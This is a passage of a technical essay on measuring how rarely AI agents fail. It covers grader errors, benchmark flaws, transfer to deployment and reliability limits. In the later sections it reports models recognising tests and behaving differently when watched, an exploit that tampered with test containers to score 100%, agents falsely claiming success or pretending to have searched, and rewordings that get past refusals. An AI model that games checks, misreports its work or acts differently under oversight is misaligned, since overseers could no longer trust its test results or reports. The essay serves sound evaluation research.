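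However, the program's score rises every time the same task fails again, which favours returning to tasks that fail often. The agent, based on GPT-4o, failed about 40% of its runs, so this test was very different from a search for a rare deletion. Of the 70 tasks, 24 never failed, but none had more than 17 runs. Even 17 runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 16% on a task's failure rate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task as safe because the program stopped testing it.

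### Evidence that would settle the split

When failures are common, a pilot of two or three runs per task gives rough estimates of τ² and w. These estimates, together with the costs of a new task and of a run, determine the best split between tasks and runs for estimating a population mean.

The same pilot is nearly useless when failures are rare. Three runs of every task in either of the 100-task suites above would produce no failures 86% of the time. A more efficient approach is to keep cycling through the tasks until one fails, which takes about 2,000 runs on average in either suite, and then run that task another 100 times. The extra runs have a 99% chance of producing another failure if the task fails 5% of the time, but only a 5% chance if it fails once in 2,000 runs. The tester should leave the original failure out of the estimate of that task's failure rate, because that failure is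 the reason for the extra runs.

If the failure doesn't recur, it makes more sense to spread further runs across the suite than to concentrate on that task. If it does recur, a user who will perform that job needs more runs of it, while someone responsible for many different jobs needs to know how common such tasks are. Finding one bad task in a random suite of 100 is compatible with up to 4.7% of all tasks being bad, at 95% confidence. Only new tasks that resemble users' jobs can narrow that range.

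## When the grader errs more often than the agent fails

A failure that recurs when the tester reruns a task may be the grader's mistake rather than the agent's. If a grading script mistakes one harmless way of tidying a folder for a deletion, it will make this mistake every time the agent tidies that way, and more runs will seem to confirm the failure. The grader has to be more accurate when real failures are rarer.

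### Mostly false alarms

The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of clean runs that the grader flags as failures. The *share caught*, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, the grader flags this share of all runs:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and the grader catches 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs, the average result would be:

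| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of runs, eleven times the true failure rate, and only 8% of the flags are real. In 100,000 runs, catching every failure would add 10 flags, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 500. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels which posts break the rules. The team therefore writes the model's instructions to minimise false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations.

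High agreement with human graders is weak evidence that a grader can be trusted. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human grader on 99.9% of the runs above. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### Why the usual correction breaks down

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It solves the equation above for p:

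p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or exactly 1 in 1,000. But the tester has to estimate f and s, usually by having people label some runs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the correction for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates.

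With 500 labelled clean runs, a false alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% margin is nearly one point either way. The failure rate being measured is only 0.1%. The corrected failure rate is 0.55% if the grader flags 3 of the 500 clean runs, 0.1% if it flags 5, and −0.35% if it flags 7. Lee and colleagues' interval runs from zero to about 1%. Running the agent another million times would barely narrow that interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 labels.

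Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports them in three of four cases on a dataset where one error rate was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. In the example above, where the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a tester who did that would report a failure rate of zero in 38% of tests.

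People would have to label about 1.2 million clean runs to bring the standard error down to 10% of the failure rate. Labelling 100,000 random runs and counting the failures would give the same precision without a grader. In general, when the false alarm rate exceeds the failure rate, calibrating the grader takes more labels than counting failures directly.

Reusing error rates measured on another agent saves labels, but those rates may not hold for the new agent. Lee and colleagues' correction allows the labelled runs to contain a different proportion of failures, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which the error rates varied with run length. Three model graders wrongly failed 12% to 16% of the successful runs in the shortest third, and 52% to 82% in the longest.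 Such graders would therefore have a higher false alarm rate on an agent that takes more steps.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the shortcut on 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates from the older one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The formula divides any change in the grader's errors by s − f, which was only 0.2 to 0.4 for these graders, so it made small changes several times larger.

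### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader catches only a share s of failures, each run has a probability of at least sp of being flagged. When n runs produce no flags, the rule of three therefore limits sp, not p, to 3/n. The upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/(ns)

For 200 runs with no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.7% if the grader catches 90% of failures, 3% if it catches half, and 7.5% if it catches a fifth. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,990 runs with a grader that catches half the failures, compared with 2,995 with one that catches them all.

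If the agent's own failures are very few, the tester can't measure s on them. The tester can plant failures instead, for example by deleting a protected file in copies of finished runs. If the grader catches all of 50 planted failures, the 95% lower limit on s is 94%. This limit applies only to failures like the planted ones.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that s can vary widely from one fault to another. In a simulated customer-service desk, the planted faults included four sentences that each made the customer a promise the agent had no basis for. A model grader told to check every step flagged one of the sentences every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Its average detection rate across the four was 18%, and a bound based on that average would be far too low for an agent prone to the three it usually missed.

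A grader can also write down a suspected failure in a conversation that still passes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, which would suggest an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The final verdict didn't take the grader's notes or scores into account, and a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. This was one company's system, but any tester can check for the same fault by planting a failure and seeing whether the final verdict changes.

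### How accurate graders are

Li compared three model graders' verdicts with the official test results on 8,743 patches, which 35 agents wrote for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The graders had the problem description and the patch but could not run the code. The table gives the median across agents, with the range in brackets.

| Grader | Failed patches caught | Good patches wrongly flagged |
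|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% (5–93%) | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (10–91%) | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% (31–98%) | 22% |

The graders were more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. So a new version of an agent could seem to fail less often partly because its failures are more convincing. In one comparison, the solve rate measured by the tests fell by 0.4 points, while the rates measured by two of the graders rose by 8 and 9.6 points.

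A grader can be much more accurate when it sees more evidence. Mohammadi used 100 clean runs and 300 with one planted fault each. A 14-billion-parameter model flagged 33 of the clean runs when it saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of the clean runs and caught 86% of the faults. But finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if the agent failed once in 1,000 runs, only about 2% of the grader's flags would be real failures. More context isn't always enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could tell real successes from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. None had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

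Programmatic checkers also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the checker had rejected a valid result, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. The error rate depended on the type of check: 5 of 23 failure verdicts were wrong on WebArena, which partly matches the text of answers, and none of 24 were wrong on WorkArena, which checks database records. Most of the failure verdicts were correct because agents fail often on these benchmarks. If failures had been rare, most of the failure verdicts from the same checkers would have been wrong.

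Coding benchmarks have similar faults. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. Because the reviewed tasks were selected for being hard, this rate can't be applied to the whole suite, but at least 82 of its 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

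VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve ran ten agent configurations three times each on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a language model judged the patches. The official tests had passed 8.5% of the wrong patches and failed 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Yet in *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) confirmed defects in the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, 57 of 146 in τ²-bench and 6 of 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both results for DeepSWE could be right, because a checker can have a defect that agents' patches rarely expose.

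Human verdicts vary too, especially when the standard is subjective. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and METR estimates that they would reject about half of those that pass the tests. But they accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Judging whether a protected file is missing is much easier than judging whether a patch should be merged.

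### Checking the final state

Resetting the environment makes that question easy for a program to answer too. The script in the file-management example, for instance, could also compare the files' contents with the originals. The *Veritas* paper argues that the final state should override the transcript whenever both are relevant, because the transcript is easier to fake.

The tester should try the script on an untouched folder, on one with a protected file missing, and on one with a protected file emptied. The tester should also keep the script and its list of files where the agent can't change them. The *Veritas* paper cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding and command-line benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify.

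A grading program can detect only what its author wrote it to check. Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught all 200 faults of four kinds and none of the 100 faults of two others. Comparing final states would likewise miss that the agent deleted a file and then restored it, or that it emailed a private file to someone. Detecting such failures requires a log of the agent's actions or a model grader. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a job, combines a mechanical check with a model grader that flags too much. It reports the mechanically verified violations as a lower bound, and uses the Rogan-Gladen correction only to gauge how much the grader's errors might matter.

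### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

People can also review every flag. In the example above, 1,089 reviews at five minutes each would take about 90 hours and confirm 90 failures. False alarms would then take up reviewers' time but would not distort the estimate, as long as the reviewers were accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 10 failures to the count.

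Reviewing flags can't reveal the 10 failures that the grader missed, so the tester has to audit a random sample of unflagged runs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) applies the rule of three to this kind of audit. If 3,000 sampled runs contain no failures, the failure rate among unflagged runs is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. That limit is ten times the actual rate of missed failures in the example. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require people to read about 30,000 runs.

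The tester can combine the two by weighting each confirmed failure by one divided by the probability that its run was reviewed. Ameur and colleagues recommend this approach because the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, and doesn't depend on error rates from another agent. Suppose people review every flag and a random 2% of the other runs, about 1,980 in all. They have an 82% chance of finding none of the 10 failures the grader missed, which gives an estimate of 90 failures instead of 100. If they find one, it counts as 50 and the estimate rises to 140. Reviewing more of the runs in which the agent deleted something would reduce this spread.

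Asking the same grader to vote several times is cheaper but helps less. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking the majority of three votes. If a grader is wrong about a run more often than not, the majority vote will be wrong even more often.

### Runs that fool the grader

Importance sampling makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the grader's errors. Angell and colleagues relied on a judge model's verdicts, so their method estimates how often the judge would flag the original model. If real failures happen once in a million runs and false alarms once in 10,000, a very precise estimate would still be about a hundred times too high.

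Training a proposal model on the grader's verdicts could make matters worse, because training rewards every flagged run, and harmless runs that look like failures may be easier to produce than real ones. Failures that the grader misses earn no reward, so the proposal may never produce them. False alarms are at least easy to remove: if half of 500 proposal runs are flagged, a person can read all 250 and set the weight of each false alarm to zero. With splitting, the tester should read flagged runs from several different snapshots, because the grader can misjudge all the copies of one snapshot in the same way.

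Extrapolating from the ten highest failure rates has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs on each of 1,000 tasks, but on ten of them the grader marks correct results as failures in 20% of runs. All ten points used to fit the line would then come from the grader's errors, and so would the forecast for the worst of 100,000 tasks. The tester should read flagged runs from those ten tasks before fitting the line.

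Forecasts of how many tasks will ever fail are sensitive to even a low false alarm rate, because each new run is another chance for the grader to wrongly report a failure. The same problem arises with the 10,000 answers to each harmful request.

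## What a fixed-environment rate says about failures in use

Even with a perfect grader, a failure rate measured in a fixed environment describes only one task. Users will give the agent many other jobs, in environments that nobody has reset. How well the measured rate predicts failures in those jobs depends on how common each kind of job is and how closely the test resembles it.

### Failures in use as a weighted sum

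Let wᵢ be the share of jobs in use that match task i, and pᵢ the agent's failure rate on that task. The failure rate in use is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where the weights add up to 1. A job with different files, a different date or a differently worded instruction is a different task, so the sum has far more terms than any suite has tasks.

The table groups the file-management agent's jobs into three kinds, with invented numbers.

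| Kind of folder | Share of jobs | Failure rate | Failures per million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Shared with other people | 2.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 29 |
| Links to protected files elsewhere | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 500 |

The total is 539 failures per million jobs, or about 1 in 1,900. A tester who measured only the ordinary folder would estimate 1 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 54. At a company where 1% of folders contain such links, the same agent would fail about once in 200 jobs.

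A fixed suite doesn't show how often each task comes up in use. The tester can estimate this from records of earlier use, if there are any, but people may give a better agent harder jobs. The suite also provides no evidence about tasks it leaves out. If it covers 99% of jobs and the agent never fails on those, the failure rate in use could still be as high as 1%.

### Why testers fix the environment anyway

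Repeating one task in a fixed environment isolates the agent's randomness and makes failures easier to study. If the agent deletes a protected file once in 50 runs, the tester can change one line of the instructions and see whether the rate falls. This is harder to do for a failure in use, because the user's folder has usually changed by the time anyone investigates.

Fixed tasks also allow a fair comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose the old version fails on 1 in 10,000 easy jobs and 1 in 100 hard ones, and 1% of its jobs are hard. The new version halves both rates, so users trust it with more hard jobs, until 10% of its jobs are hard. The failure rate in use rises from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,800, although the new version is better at both kinds of job.

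*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to explain changes from production data alone. It tracked reviewers' scores for an agent used in interviews and found the largest shift seven weeks after the most recent update. The update might have taken time to show its full effect, an unrecorded change might have reached users, or the people in the interviews might have changed. The record of software changes was not enough to tell which. Repeating a fixed set of interviews throughout would have helped to tell whether the agent or the people had changed.

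### Small changes to the task

The instruction is part of the task, and small changes to it can have large effects. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests. In one extreme example, a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

These are the most extreme of 25 rewordings, and the lowest estimates are hard to check because importance sampling can miss failures. But the high rates contribute most to the weighted sum. If people used all 26 wordings equally often, the rewording with the highest rate would alone bring Phi-4's average to at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times its estimated rate for the original. Harmful requests may be unusually sensitive to wording, because safety training teaches models to refuse them and a rewording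 can avoid triggering the refusal. The result is a good reason to test several wordings, though it doesn't show that deletion rates vary as much.

To test agents on ordinary tasks, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction five times, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of the tools and their data, for example by renaming fields. For each kind of change, they divided the agent's accuracy after the change by its original accuracy and capped the score at 1. Most models coped well with tool failures and altered formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied substantially.

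A ratio of accuracies barely changes when rare failures become much more common. If a change raised an agent's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its accuracy would fall from 99.99% to 99%, and the ratio would still be 0.99. A tester who cares about deletions should compare the deletion rates.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that benchmarks should move beyond fixed environments and be able to generate variations of a task, because databases, data formats and tools all change in use. Testers can do this and keep the benefits of a fixed environment if they generate many variations at random, save each one, and run the agent on it repeatedly from the same state.

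### Forecasts compared with rates in use

The best direct evidence on transfer comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses as their forecast for the new model, and after its release they applied the same graders to real conversations. Because the sampled conversations reflect what people actually ask, each kind of request has approximately the right weight without anyone having to estimate it.

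The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. Among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the subset where they could be compared with a test made of difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the test 54%. But overall, the forecasts were not more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

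The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test system and the real one, such as how the tools behaved, rather than from an outdated mix of conversations. If the systems had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

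The forecasts and the later measurements used the same graders, so their agreement is not evidence that the graders are accurate. For rare misbehaviour, the agreement may mostly reflect a grader making the same mistakes before and after release.

Agents are harder to forecast than conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains few conversations involving such work.

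Testing an unreleased agent on live systems can also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. When a model was asked to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources. A simulation that looks real could still get a rare tool response wrong, and that response might trigger the failure.

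### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests, which included SWE-bench, as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

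That experiment shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not usually consider whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore looked for reasoning about the oversight process in GPT-5.2's own transcripts. They found it in 62% to 76% of samples from tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A monitor judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments. This is evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the failure rate changes.

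An agent that recognises a test could fail much less often in it than in use. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs and never deletes a protected file in those, but deletes one in 1 of every 1,000 other runs, the measured rate is 1 in 10,000. On the same job in use, where it may see no signs of a test, the rate could be ten times higher. More runs won't correct this, because every run starts with the same clues, such as invented file names and an implausible date. The tester could replace these with realistic ones and see whether the failure rate changes.

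### Incidents without a total

Reports from actual use show that agents fail outside tests, but these reports rarely establish a failure rate. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026), and it disclosed four more in October (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from various sources in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention.

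Like the earlier public reports of misused files, these counts cannot give a rate without the total number of runs. They may also be too low, because OpenAI did not discover or disclose two of the October incidents, both of which it labelled critical, until months after they happened.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools so that investigators can find an incident's cause. To estimate a failure rate, they would also need to know how many comparable runs there were, including those without incidents, and roughly how many failures went unnoticed.

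### Why testing can't establish the lowest rates

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The table shows some of their targets, with the rate of deaths on US roads for comparison. The last column gives the amount of failure-free testing needed, by the rule of three, for a 95% upper bound equal to each rate.

| System | Failure rate | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
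| Safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level of the standard IEC 61508 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 uses |
| Human drivers in the US, deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Aircraft, catastrophic failures | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| Processor for urban trains | 1 per trillion hours | 3 trillion hours |

The SIL 4 and aircraft targets are as Rabanser and colleagues give them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the train target and explains that the aircraft target is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

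Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would take over a million years on average with one copy running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the observer had no useful information beforehand, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

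t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a stretch without failures, there is an even chance of another clean stretch of the same length, as with the 200 clean runs earlier. An observer must therefore have seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. They also warned that this reliability applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from a test in another.

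Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

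Agents are easier to test than aircraft because a tester can run thousands of sandboxes at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for such exceptions. A system that receives one input a month in use, but can process ten a second in a test, could be tested to their target in 16 days instead of over a million years. If an agent's run takes ten minutes, 1,000 sandboxes could complete 3 million runs in three weeks, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in a million. At the earlier price of $3.26 per run, this would cost about $10 million. A bound of 1 in a billion would take 57 years and cost about $10 billion. Either bound would apply only to the tested task.

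The target failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure does, so an agent that tidies folders doesn't need a rate as low as an aircraft's. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing even for software at SIL 4, its strictest safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

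### Prior evidence, safeguards and monitoring

Besides testing, engineers can use *prior evidence*, such as the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has produced n products and all met their target, an observer who started with no other information should give the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of meeting its target. After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new model with new abilities. Strong prior beliefs can also be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are extremely improbable often turn out to be wrong.

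*Independent safeguards* could reduce failures much more. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and the system follows the majority, the system fails only when at least two programs fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume independence. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so one version's failure on an input makes another's more likely.

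The same problem could affect a second model that checks an agent's delete commands. Suppose the agent tries to delete a protected file once in 10,000 runs and the checker misses 1% of bad commands. The combined failure rate would be 1 in a million if the two models' errors were independent, but a misleading link could confuse both. If the checker misses half of the agent's bad commands, the combined rate is 1 in 20,000. The tester therefore needs to measure the checker's miss rate on the agent's failures.

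A safeguard is stronger if it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. If the file system denies the agent permission to delete protected files, the agent can't delete them unless the permissions are set incorrectly or it finds a way around them. Backups make each deletion less harmful but don't lower the rate of deletions.

Monitoring after release provides evidence from the jobs people actually do. Kalra and Paddock call for regulations that can adapt as such evidence arrives. Suppose a company releases its agent to a few users who make 10,000 runs a day. After 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 for jobs like theirs, provided that the monitoring catches every failure. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent will fail about ten times on the first day, so the company should begin with jobs where it can undo the damage.

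This bound can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single release than between one release and the next, although changes to the system during each release may explain some of this. Fixing a failure may also introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Failure-free runs from before the fix are therefore only indirect evidence about the new version.

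### How to measure the transfer

A developer could check how well a suite predicts failures in use by measuring how often the same agent fails in the same way in three settings: on the suite, in use, and when repeating a random sample of real jobs in restored copies of their environments. If the agent fails more often on the repeated jobs than on the suite, the suite has the wrong mix of tasks. If it fails more often on the same jobs in use than in the restored copies, the copies are unrealistic or the agent recognises them as tests. The developer should publish its forecast of the rate in use before release, and afterwards publish the number of runs and failures behind each rate.

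Such a study is feasible for fairly common failures. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 25,000 independent runs at each rate. At the earlier price, each set run in a sandbox costs about $80,000. Distinguishing rates a thousand times lower takes about 25 million runs at each rate.

If forecasts for many agents and many kinds of common failure proved accurate to within a factor of two or three, that would be good evidence that testers can use them for similar failures, but weaker evidence that they can use them for the rarest ones. Butler and Finelli made the same point about software reliability models, which experiments can refute at measurable failure rates but can't confirm at rates too low to measure. A deletion that happens once in a million runs may be caused by something that doesn't cause the once-in-a-thousand deletions, such as an unusual link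 that no restored folder contains.
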